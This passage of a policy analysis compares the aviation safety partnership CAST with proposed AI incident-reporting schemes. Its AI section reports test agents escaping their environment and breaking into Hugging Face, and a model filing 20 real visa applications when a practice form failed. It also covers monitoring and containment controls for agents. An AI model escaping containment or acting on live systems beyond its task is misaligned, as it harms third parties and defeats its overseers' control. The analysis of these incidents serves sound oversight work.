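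The policy's central principle would not have been enough on its own. When the automation surprised the captain, he did move to more direct control by disconnecting the autopilot, but he wrongly assumed that the autothrottle was still controlling the speed. The 767 captain in the SE-30 study who forgot to add power had made a similar mistake. The policy's advice on monitoring was more relevant, since the captain could have noticed the problem in time by glancing at the mode label or the airspeed.

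The Asiana accident shows that mode confusion could still cause a well-equipped modern airliner to crash, even with three pilots in the cockpit. It is not evidence that CAST failed, because Asiana is a South Korean airline and had made no commitment to CAST. Matthews reported in 2007 that Korea had adopted some of CAST's measures, but he did not list them.

It also shows that CAST's outcome measure can detect little of this. The US figures exclude the accident because they cover only US carriers. If a US airline had been flying, the crash would have added 3/307, or about 0.01 planeloads. About a hundred such accidents would equal one crash without survivors.

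### The goal for 2025

CAST's second goal was to cut US fatality risk by at least 50 percent from 2010 to 2025. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) gives the latest official total, 65 fatal or hull-loss accidents on Part 121 flights, with a combined fatality risk of 13.9 planeloads. Loss of control ranks second among the causes, after failures of systems other than the engines. Because the total combines years before and after 2010, it does not show how much progress CAST had made toward its goal.

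The average for 2000–2022 is 0.6 planeloads and 2.8 accidents a year. For a rough comparison, an earlier CAST chart shows 128 accidents for 1987–2011, or 5.1 a year. The two periods share 12 years, so the improvement between the early and late years was probably larger than these averages suggest.

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people, according to BriefGlance's *Crowded Skies* (2026). The jet was on a Part 121 flight and all 64 people aboard died, so the collision adds exactly one planeload to the count, which excludes the three soldiers in the helicopter. CAST's cost estimates imply about 12 million US airline flights a year, so one planeload equals 0.08 per million flights, compared with an average of about 0.05 for 2000–2022.

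In November of the same year, a UPS cargo jet crashed on takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, killing all three crew members and several people on the ground. CAST's data include cargo flights, so this crash also counts as a full planeload because everyone aboard died. The count excludes deaths on the ground. With the collision, the total for 2025 is at least two planeloads, more than three times the yearly average.

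Whether CAST met its goal depends on the averaging period and the starting value, and CAST's statement of the goal specifies neither. Over the five years to 2025, these two accidents alone would contribute 0.4 planeloads a year. If the starting value is the 2000–2022 average, the target is half of that, or 0.3, so CAST would have missed it even if nobody had died in the other four years. Over ten years, the two accidents would contribute only 0.2, and the result would depend on the decade's other crashes.

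Because of chance, accident counts over a short period are unreliable evidence of whether flying has become safer. If every fatal accident killed everyone aboard and the true risk were 0.6 planeloads a year, one would expect three such accidents in five years. There would still be a 20 percent chance of one or none, which would look like a great success. If CAST had cut that risk in half, there would be a 19 percent chance of three or more, which would look as if nothing had changed.

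The worldwide figures for 2025 are ambiguous in the same way. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 101 airliner accidents, 28 percent fewer than in 2024, but BriefGlance reports that deaths rose from 268 to more than 400.

The Washington collision is little evidence about cockpit automation, since no airline could have removed the hazard by changing its automation policy. It does support the warnings that past accidents are an incomplete guide. CAST's list of causes for 2000–2022 has no category for midair collisions, presumably because there had been none to count. CAST knew of the risk, however, and in its first decade had created a team to study midair collisions and other remaining hazards. After the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board made 33 recommendations to the FAA, which controls the airspace rules, and the Army, which controls the helicopters.

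### Evidence that would isolate the automation measures

Accidents will always be too rare to test SE-30, but data from ordinary flights could test it. ASIAS already has detailed definitions of warning signs, which ICAO has passed on to its regional safety group for the Americas. One is a crew's delay in reducing the angle of attack after a stall warning, indicated, for example, by a warning that lasts more than six seconds. This is a fair test of the stall training in SE 196 because it measures the response the training is supposed to improve.

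Other indicators each cover too many enhancements. The ASIAS count of unstable approaches is meant to monitor at least 13, on subjects from approach procedures to safety culture and maintenance. If unstable approaches become rarer, CAST can reasonably conclude that something is working, but it can't tell from the count which enhancements are responsible.

For SE-30, analysts would need an indicator of mode confusion itself. They could count how often an aircraft falls well below its target speed while the autothrottle is not controlling speed, and measure how long a pilot takes to add thrust. The approach at San Francisco would have stood out clearly on these measures, as would less dramatic cases in which the crew noticed in time.

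They would also need to know when each airline adopted the policy. They could then compare the change at airlines that had adopted it with the change over the same months at airlines that had not. In a hypothetical example, low-speed events fall from 10 to 6 per 10,000 flights in the first group and from 10 to 8 in the second. New aircraft and other general improvements would explain a drop of 2 in each group, and the policy would probably explain the further drop of 2 in the first. With a million flights in each group and period, chance would rarely produce a difference that large, and US airlines make about 12 million flights a year.

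The comparison could still mislead if the early adopters were more careful airlines that were improving faster anyway. Analysts could check for this by looking at several years of data before adoption and by comparing crews on the same type of aircraft. An airline could run a better test by introducing new training at randomly chosen pilot bases a year before the others. Cockpit observers could then check whether the trained crews read the mode labels and cross-checked their settings more often. If they did not, a drop in low-speed events would probably have another cause.

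Most of what is needed to measure the enhancements' effect exists. ASIAS holds flight data, recorders on modern aircraft store the active modes, and LOSA provides a method for observing crews. But there is no reliable record of who adopted the enhancements. The FAA could match such a record with flight data inside ASIAS and publish only the overall result.

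## Did voluntary action replace rulemaking?

The FAA says CAST's measures can be as effective as rules and take less time. The dates mostly support the claim about time, but the claim about effectiveness is more doubtful. Airlines began to install terrain warning equipment voluntarily and agreed through CAST to train pilots for stalls and upsets. The FAA later made both compulsory. Airline automation policy, the subject of SE-30, is the main case in which the FAA has relied on recommendations alone.

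A voluntary measure can replace a rule by making it unnecessary, or prepare for one by showing that a remedy works. It can also supplement an existing rule, or delay a new one by giving regulators and companies a reason to wait. One measure can have several of these effects, because some airlines adopt it early and others never do.

### Terrain warning equipment

Large US airlines have had to carry a basic ground proximity warning system since the 1970s. On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 equipped with this system hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The warning came too late for the crew to avoid the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot write rules, asked the FAA to study an enhanced system that warns of terrain ahead, and to require it if it worked. Government researchers concluded that the enhanced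 system could have prevented at least 95 percent of the terrain accidents they examined.

The FAA proposed a rule in August 1998 and issued it on 29 March 2000. Aircraft built after 29 March 2002 had to come with the equipment, and older ones had to have it by 29 March 2005. The rule covers all jets and turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines) flown by Part 121 carriers, and most others with six or more passenger seats.

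Many airlines acted before the rule required it, and members of the Air Transport Association had announced that they would equip their whole fleets with terrain warning systems. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), which contains the rule and the agency's reasoning, shows how much progress Part 121 carriers had made by mid-1999.

| Aircraft | In the fleet | Equipped or on order | Share |
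|---|---|---|---|
| Jets | 5,362 | 3,173 | 59 percent |
| Turboprops | 1,545 | 165 | 11 percent |
| Total | 6,907 | 3,338 | 48 percent |

(The FAA also put voluntary compliance among turboprops at 30 percent, apparently because it included about 315 aircraft that airlines were going to retire.)

Voluntary action was weakest among turboprops, where the FAA expected the equipment to improve safety more per hour flown. It estimated that, compared with the basic system, the equipment would prevent 0.118 accidents per million flight hours on turboprops and 0.038 on jets. These rates come from only two turboprop accidents and four jet accidents, so the threefold difference is uncertain. Turboprops also usually carry fewer people. But the FAA had no indication that the remaining operators were safe enough without a rule. Among charter aircraft with six to nine seats, it estimated that operators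 had equipped 275 of 2,455, or 11 percent.

Some of these operators opposed the rule or its timetable. Piedmont Airlines and US Airways wanted turboprops exempted because many had only recently received the basic system. The Regional Airline Association asked for up to eight years to equip the smallest aircraft. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private flyers, argued that owners would install equipment voluntarily if the FAA followed the advice of a joint government and industry team, and that this would prevent more accidents than a mandate. The FAA answered that many owners "do not take voluntary action" and that it therefore had to require the equipment.

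The National Business Aviation Association also disputed the evidence, counting six relevant accidents to business and private aircraft where the government's researchers had counted 44. It excluded crashes that it attributed to other causes, such as a badly flown approach. The FAA replied that no accident has a single cause and that a crew that makes such a mistake can still benefit from a warning. The FAA's argument is better, since the equipment is meant to warn crews who have already made a mistake. The association's president nevertheless complained that the decision seemed to ignore business aviation's "excellent safety record" (NBAA (2000)).

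The early adopters made the rule easier to justify. The FAA left their aircraft out of the costs and benefits, and estimated that equipping the rest of the Part 121 fleet would cost $151 million and bring $494 million in benefits. Federal law requires an additional assessment for a rule that costs companies $100 million or more in one year. The FAA said the rule would stay below that threshold, partly because so many operators had already bought the equipment. The airlines' trade association asked that earlier installations count toward compliance, and the FAA agreed, so an airline that had already installed the equipment had little to lose from a rule that made its competitors pay for it too.

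The proposal also made the equipment cheaper. One manufacturer had dominated the market, but after the FAA published its plans, several others developed competing systems, and the dominant manufacturer lowered its prices. In response to comments from small operators, the FAA allowed them to install a simpler version, which saved business and private owners more than $200 million.

CAST includes the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) in its program as SE-1. In *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, the FAA's final report to CAST on the measure, Potter (2006) describes the rule as the means of carrying it out. By then the equipment protected at least 95 percent of the people flying on US carriers. CAST chose a successful remedy, but near-complete coverage depended on a legal deadline. Voluntary purchases prepared for the rule, and the two later CAST measures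 against false alerts supplemented it.

### Stall and upset training

CAST did not regard voluntary training as a substitute for a rule when it adopted SE-31 in 2003. Its plan also called on the FAA to make the classroom part of the training compulsory.

The FAA had already proposed new training rules in January 2009 when Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, the next month, killing 50 people. The crash led Congress to get involved.

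The FAA first responded with a mixture of voluntary and binding measures. In a June 2009 "call to action", it sought industry pledges to take steps that included publishing a code of ethics for pilots and holding regular safety meetings between large airlines and their regional partners. One of its first actions afterward was to set up a committee to recommend new rules on pilots' working hours and rest, according to AeroSafety World (2009).

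Congress went further in the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of August 2010. According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather*, Congress ordered the agency to require training in recognizing, avoiding and recovering from stalls and upsets. The deadline for the wider training rule was 1 October 2011.

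The FAA missed the deadline by two years. Guzzetti (2012), an official of the Office of Inspector General, told Congress in *The State of Aviation Safety and FAA's Oversight of the National Airspace* that the delay was partly due to strong industry opposition. Companies complained that the 2009 proposal prescribed training hours instead of focusing on the skills pilots most needed. This objection is serious because a pilot can sit through the required hours without learning to recover from a stall. The FAA published a revised proposal in May 2011.

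The FAA published the final rule on 12 November 2013. It requires stall and upset training, more manual flying practice, training in monitoring, and remedial training for pilots who perform poorly, according to the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013). It took effect in March 2014, and airlines then had five years to comply. They also needed suitable simulators, but the FAA did not issue the technical standards for these until 30 March 2016, according to its *Air Carrier Training*.

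CAST adopted its own newer measure, SE 196, in August 2013, three months before the final rule. Airlines were to revise their courses by August 2016, two and a half years before the legal deadline, so the measure could have given many pilots the training earlier. But airlines already knew that Congress had ordered a rule, which would have given those planning new courses good reason to start early even without CAST. The dates therefore don't show how much of any early training was due to CAST and how much to the expected rule.

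Rules can also be slow to produce results. When the Office of Inspector General published its audit of cockpit automation in January 2016, the FAA was still working on guidance on how airlines should meet the 2013 requirements for monitoring and manual flying, according to 50skyshades' *FAA failing to ensure airline pilots retain flying skills, report shows*. Unlike with voluntary measures, however, every airline eventually had to comply.

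The same law also led to new limits on pilots' working hours. The FAA issued them in January 2012, 17 months after the law passed, although it had received more than 8,000 comments, most of them opposed. The training rule took 39 months. How long rulemaking takes, and therefore how it compares with voluntary action, depends heavily on how firmly Congress and the FAA push a particular rule.

Soon after the training rule came out, FAA Administrator Michael Huerta asked airlines for further voluntary improvements to training. He proposed a joint steering group, based on the success of CAST, that would start from the new rules, according to an FAA statement published by AviationPros. In this case the FAA meant voluntary action to supplement a rule.

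### Airline automation policy

SE-30's model policy remained voluntary. The FAA came closest to making it official in Advisory Circular 120-123, issued on 21 November 2022. The circular covers flightpath management, a term that includes manual flying, managing automation, monitoring and energy management.

The FAA's advisory circular on flight path management took a long time to produce. The 2013 report of the joint working group on cockpit automation recommended new or revised FAA guidance. The FAA set up its training committee in January 2014, and the committee began to deliver recommendations in 2015. The FAA published a draft of the circular in February 2022. In the meantime, it issued separate safety alerts on manual flying and on the duties of the two pilots. *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), an ICAO paper by the United States, lists these alerts as references.

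Much of the advice in the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) resembles SE-30. It recommends that every airline have a clear written policy, name suitable opportunities for flying by hand, and define the duties of both pilots. It also gives the "confirm, activate, monitor, intervene" routine as an example. But it differs from SE-30 in two useful ways.

SE-30 relies on levels of automation, but the FAA now advises airlines not to define these levels rigidly, except for all systems on and all systems off, because pilots can switch the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director on and off separately. The Asiana captain at San Francisco, for instance, had disconnected the autopilot but left the autothrottle engaged.

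The FAA also wants pilots to know the modes well enough to anticipate normal mode changes and to explain whether the aircraft is controlling its speed with pitch or thrust.

Like any advisory circular, this one is not binding, but it explains how to meet some rules that are. Airlines must train pilots in the subjects it covers, and under section 121.544 of the regulations they must have procedures and training for pilot monitoring. But the written policy is only something each airline "should" have. So no FAA rule appears to require SE-30's model policy, although an airline that taught its pilots nothing about automation would violate the training rules.

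The FAA does not seem to have planned a rule that SE-30 could have replaced. A detailed rule would be hard to write, because the FAA wants each airline to adapt its policy to its aircraft, routes and culture, and the right instruction for one type of autopilot may be wrong for another. A rule could still require every airline to have a policy and show it to an inspector, as European regulations already did for autopilot and autothrottle use.

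The voluntary approach also left much of the problem unsolved. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that in February 2022, more than 13 years after the model policy, the FAA cited persistent "vulnerabilities of flight crew automation management". This weakens any claim that SE-30 had made further action unnecessary, though it does not prove that a rule would have worked better.

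### Rules on cockpit design

Two design rules came into force while CAST was working on the same problems. One was the amended section 25.1329, on flight guidance equipment, which the FAA proposed in August 2004 and which took effect in May 2006. Rosenkrans reports that, to reduce mode confusion, manufacturers of new designs must now consider mistakes pilots have made before, such as turning the heading knob instead of the speed knob, or changing a mode by brushing against a switch that moves too easily.

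Section 25.1302, which the FAA added in 2013, covers cockpit equipment more generally. It requires equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also help pilots detect and correct their errors.

CAST relied on the first of these rules for SE-32, its measure on autopilot design. Rosenkrans quotes a description of CAST's 2003 measures on mode confusion as a "short-term tactical solution", and airlines used training and procedures to manage the problem until the new standards arrived. Voluntary action therefore protected existing fleets temporarily, but the lasting change to aircraft design came through a rule.

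### How long rules and voluntary measures took

The table counts years from the accident or report that made each problem clear, but other starting dates are possible. If the count for automation policy began with CAST's own 2003 study, for instance, SE-30 would have taken five and a half years instead of 12.

| Problem | Start of the count | Voluntary action | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning equipment | Cali crash, December 1995 | Nearly half the airline fleet equipped or on order by mid-1999: 3.5 years | Issued March 2000: 4 years. Final deadline March 2005: 9 years |
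| Stall and upset training | CAST report, February 2003 | SE-31 training due by about 2006: 3 years | Issued November 2013: 11 years. Final deadline March 2019: 16 years |
| Autopilot design | FAA report, June 1996 | SE-32 plan, 2003: 7 years | In force May 2006: 10 years, for new designs only |
| Airline automation policy | FAA report, June 1996 | SE-30 model policy, August 2008: 12 years | None. Advisory circular, November 2022: 26 years |
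| Low airspeed alerts on existing aircraft | Advisory group report, March 2013 | First action of SE 192 closed, April 2015: 2 years | None begun by August 2014 |

Voluntary action came first in every row, sometimes by a decade or more, but the two columns measure different things. A legal deadline applies to every airline, while a CAST date shows when members agreed on a measure, planned to finish it or closed it. Only the terrain figures count aircraft, and they include orders the manufacturer had not yet filled.

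The value of a voluntary measure's head start depends on how many airlines adopt it. As a simplified example, suppose a voluntary measure reaches half of the fleet after three years and no more after that, while a rule reaches the whole fleet after nine years. Over the first 12 years, the voluntary measure provides the equivalent of 4.5 years of protection for the whole fleet, and the rule provides three. The totals are equal after 15 years, and the rule provides more after that. Using both provides six years of full protection after 12 years and nine after 15, which is more than either provides alone.

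The terrain equipment followed roughly this last course. Voluntary purchases protected many passengers years before a rule could take effect, and the rule then covered the operators who would not have bought the equipment. If the FAA had dropped its proposal because of the airlines' early progress, most turboprops might have flown without the equipment.

### Whether CAST weakened the case for rules

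Some companies have cited joint safety work to argue against a rule. During the terrain rulemaking, the National Business Aviation Association and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association asked the FAA to wait for a report from the joint team on private flying, which might recommend cheaper remedies. Both associations had members on that team, and the manufacturers' association co-chaired it.

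The FAA refused. It noted that the team had finished its report in April 1999 and was emphasizing training, which had not been enough to prevent such crashes. The agency wrote that continuing to wait for more research while people died would be "a dereliction of duty". It added that the airline experts working on the same hazard had made the warning equipment their main remedy. Both sides thus drew arguments from the joint analysis, and the FAA used it to support the rule.

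The Air Line Pilots Association, a founding member of the group that became CAST, also wanted the rule quickly. It urged the FAA not to let objections from business and private operators delay protection for airline passengers. The union evidently still wanted binding requirements even though it belonged to a voluntary partnership.

Low airspeed alerts are the most plausible case of voluntary action delaying a rule. SE 192 at first covered only aircraft with a ready-made modification, but it may still have made the gap look smaller than it was. However, the FAA's advisory group gave other reasons for not wanting a rule yet. Guzzetti blamed industry opposition for the delay to the stall training rule and did not mention CAST, which suggests that CAST did not cause that delay either.

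CAST could also discourage rules without leaving a public record. Its scoring system gives a remedy fewer points if it needs a new regulation, so its experts may drop a proposal before the FAA considers it. Officials who expect airlines to act voluntarily may decide not to start a rulemaking that would take years. Nobody can count the rules that were never written for these reasons, so the lack of a documented example is only weak evidence that there were none.

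Congress has treated voluntary programs and rules as complementary. The 2010 law that ordered the training rule also required the FAA to report on airlines' voluntary safety programs and plan for their wider use. By January 2012, 70 percent of Part 121 carriers had at least one of the programs, up from 59 percent two years earlier, according to Guzzetti.

Safety management systems followed much the same path as the terrain equipment. The FAA began a voluntary trial in 2007, which let carriers share experience and helped the agency write its guidance. By 2012, 73 of 88 Part 121 carriers were taking part. Of the 15 that were not, 14 had fewer than 20 aircraft. Small companies worried that a rule would be too burdensome, and they may have been right. But the formal process reached all scheduled airlines only through a rule, which required compliance from March 2018.

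Voluntary action's main attraction is still its speed. Aviation leaders met in early 2023 to look for causes after six runway incursions involving airliners in less than three months. Aviation Week's *U.S. Safety Incidents Trigger Broad Search Of Possible Factors* (2023) described CAST as the group best placed to deliver short-term results. CAST could start work immediately using shared data, while a new rule would first need a proposal and public comments.

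Public comment is an advantage of rulemaking. The FAA received more than 200 comments on its terrain warning rule, about half of them from people in parachuting, who argued that their aircraft stayed close to the home airfield in clear daylight, and the FAA exempted them. Anyone can read the objections to that rule and the FAA's answers, whereas CAST's discussions are confidential, and an operator outside its member associations may not hear of a measure until the members have agreed on it.

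### The rules behind the voluntary measures

Every CAST measure has operated alongside binding law. Airlines need the FAA's permission to fly and must train their pilots to its standards, and manufacturers need its approval for their designs. FAA inspectors visit the airlines and can take action against violations. CAST's members therefore already had to meet a minimum standard of safety when they agreed to do more.

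Collecting safety data also depended on law. SE-10, CAST's measure on recorded flight data, needed the rule that limits the FAA's power to punish.

A rule can also limit the damage when a company ignores a voluntary measure. The FAA could not penalize an airline that disregarded CAST's request for upset training in 2006, and the airline broke no promise of its own if only its trade association had agreed to the measure. Since March 2019, omitting the training has been illegal. The FAA still cannot penalize an airline for ignoring SE-30, but the airline's pilots must pass the same checks as everyone else's, in FAA-certified aircraft.

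## Can AI companies' commitments be built on this model?

AI companies can copy parts of CAST, and some have started. Companies can set up confidential incident reporting and joint analysis without waiting for a law. The conditions that support CAST are harder to copy, especially the legal protection for shared data and a regulator that can make a successful measure compulsory. As of late 2026, AI developers have also not agreed on an outcome to measure, so they would struggle to tell whether such a program was working.

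### Who has proposed the aviation model

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, two industries in which groups of companies have helped to improve safety. It makes five recommendations to AI industry groups and two to national regulators. The industry groups include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and a consortium set up under the US AI Safety Institute. The paper argues that voluntary initiatives can use companies' expertise and resources without burdening them excessively. The White House commission of 1997 reasoned in much the same way about airlines.

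Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, wrote *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* for The Conversation in October 2025. He suggested a group modeled on CAST for AI companies, regulators and academics. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe output, and each report would go to both the company and the group. The group would also pool the data that AI systems generate and search it for threats, much as ASIAS does with flight data.

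The button would probably be less useful than pilots' reports. A pilot usually knows what the aircraft should have done, while someone who asks a chatbot a medical question may not recognize a wrong answer. And when an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) goes wrong during a company's own tests, there may be no user to press the button. The pooled data would matter more in those cases.

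Earlier reports had also compared AI with aviation. Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a report for the University of California, Berkeley, discussed aviation's lessons for AI. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposed a confidential database where AI professionals could raise ethical concerns, and a separate one for users and others affected by the technology.

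A series of incidents in the summer of 2026 led to a more concrete plan. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 August, contributors from Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco and other companies published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would confidentially collect and analyze AI incidents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's reporting system, ASRS, as an example to follow.

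According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE's members would have to report any case of an AI system entering another organization's system without authorization, as well as certain near misses. They would notify the affected organization as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Members would also preserve the agent's instructions, actions and permissions. A company would still have to report an incident if its agent mistook the environment for a simulation.

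SAFE combines features of several aviation programs. An Nvidia executive told Axios that it was modeled on ASRS, and compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. But sending SAFE an agent's logs is closer to Flight Operational Quality Assurance, which uses recorded data instead of written reports. SAFE would also recommend security controls, but the published outlines do not describe the central feature of a CAST measure, a promise by members to adopt the measure by a certain date.

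GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, goes further on this point by proposing binding rules that borrow the methods of a voluntary system. It recommends requiring developers to make plans to fix failures and having someone check that they carry them out. It also recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of serious incidents.

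### Applying CAST's steps to an AI incident

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 can show what a CAST-style measure for AI might look like. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how the company asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

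Experts following CAST's method would write at least two problem statements. One might be "test agent could reach a live website", which suggests adding a technical barrier. Another might be "earlier unauthorized actions did not stop the test", which suggests better monitoring.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, already recommends both remedies. It advises developers to restrict an agent's network access to a list of approved addresses where possible, and to route any other necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. An approved list would score well on CAST's feasibility scales because the technology exists and no new rule is needed. It would be less effective for tests that require the open internet.

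CAST would then turn the advice into a commitment. Each developer might agree to restrict its test environments within six months, with one organization in charge of checking progress. The federal practices leave out this step, so no developer has to say whether it has followed them.

### How the two settings compare

The table compares eight features that helped CAST or made its work possible.

| Feature | US airlines | AI developers in late 2026 |
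|---|---|---|
| Agreed outcome measure | Fatality risk per flight | Definitions of incidents, but no common severity score |
| Investigated accidents | Official reports going back decades | A few investigations, many of them voluntary |
| Shared operating data | Pooled from nearly all airline operations | Mostly held by each company |
| Legal protection for data | Several federal provisions | No formal safe harbor in SAFE |
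| Regulator that can make rules | FAA | State and EU reporting laws; voluntary federal practices |
| Labor at the table | Pilots' and controllers' unions are members | No union among the groups named for SAFE |
| Stable technology | Aircraft types stay in service for decades | Models change within months |
| Competition over safety | Airlines cooperate on it | Commercial pressure to spend less time on it |

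**Outcome measure.** The federal practices define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's limits or human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, because the attack is treated as the cause. NIST, NSA and CISA left severity scoring to future work, so a visa form that nobody processed and the break-in at Hugging Face would each count as one incident.

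A count of incidents would also need a denominator, such as the number of tasks given to agents. If incidents doubled in a year while tasks grew fivefold, the rate per task would fall by 60 percent. CAST can calculate a rate because it knows how many flights there are.

**Investigations.** CAST's first analysis team had ten well-documented crash reports to start from. AI has few comparable reports. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a technical report and allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. GovAI considers such investigations useful but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

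AI companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These evaluators could become something like resident accident investigators. However, they need the company's consent, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a crash without the airline's.

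**Shared data and its protection.** *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, reports that companies have detailed logs of their own failures but see little of anyone else's. It suggests ASRS as a model for a central system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated organization for sharing information, with ways to remove sensitive details first. The federal practices have opened channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. But companies that use these channels or join SAFE do not get the kind of protection that airlines demanded before they would share flight data.

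*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the practices published that month are voluntary.

State laws partly fill the gap. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will allow 72 hours from the start of 2027, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. All three laws define critical incidents in essentially the same narrow way, and according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout has clearly met the definition. California officials said the one at Hugging Face did not.

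The European Union has a broader reporting duty for the most powerful models. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether the law required this report, because its definition of a serious incident may not cover a break-in that caused no major damage.

**Labor.** Pilots' unions helped found CAST. The SAFE draft invites developers, cloud providers, independent researchers and others, but the groups Axios lists do not include a union. California's law protects employees who blow the whistle on wrongdoing, but this is different from giving them a routine way to report ordinary mistakes.

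Airlines flew many of the same aircraft types throughout CAST's first decade, so a lesson from 1998 could still be useful in 2008. The federal agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details of their AI practices, so a six-year training measure like SE 199 would be too slow for AI.

Higgins writes that CAST's members decided early on that airlines would not compete over safety. An airline that spends an extra day training its pilots loses little to its rivals. AI developers, however, are racing to release better models, and one that delays a model by two months to test it may lose customers. RAND, a research organization, has concluded that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about whether self-regulation of AI security is enough.

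### Whether companies kept their 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the original text. For example, the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers a company needs to run its model, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 363 (76 percent) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

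The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI had the highest score, with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3 percent. Anthropic had 80.0 percent, Google 76.7 and Microsoft 73.3. Apple, which had signed a year later than most, had only 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten. (The printed score for Adobe, 36.7 percent, seems to be a mistake, since the averages only work out if it is 50.0.)

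A company got a point only if the researchers found public evidence from the company itself. A zero can therefore mean that the company did nothing or kept its work private. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. The method can also inflate scores. The highest average, 92.2 percent, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that made neither got credit automatically.

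Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The abstract gives their average as 17 percent, but the results section gives 22.9 percent. The lower figure must be closer, because 11 companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators. Even if all five had met two, the average would have been 20.8 percent.

The results for information sharing are the most relevant to CAST.

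| Indicator | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

All 16 companies had joined a suitable body, the consortium under the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether its members discussed risks there. Membership is easy to count but is weak evidence of what a company shares. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last indicator, and both had agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models.

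To track CAST measures, the FAA asked airlines directly, but fewer than a third replied. Wang and colleagues could score every AI company by name, but only on what it chose to publish. In neither case did anyone routinely check inside the companies. The 53 percent for AI and the airlines' reply rate measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that AI companies were keeping their promises better.

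CAST's promises named actions and deadlines, so they were at least easier to check than the commitments AI companies made to the White House. One of those commitments was to "empower trust and safety teams", with no explanation of how. The White House also didn't set up any way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments, suited to each kind of company, and a public progress report after, for example, six months.

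The next White House agreement does not seem to have fully solved this problem. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. External audits could provide the evidence that was missing in 2023, if the companies publish the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

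### A test with carmakers

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is a similar arrangement in the car industry. Carmakers and the US Department of Transportation started it in 2018 to find out how well driver assistance systems prevent crashes. One such system is automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent.

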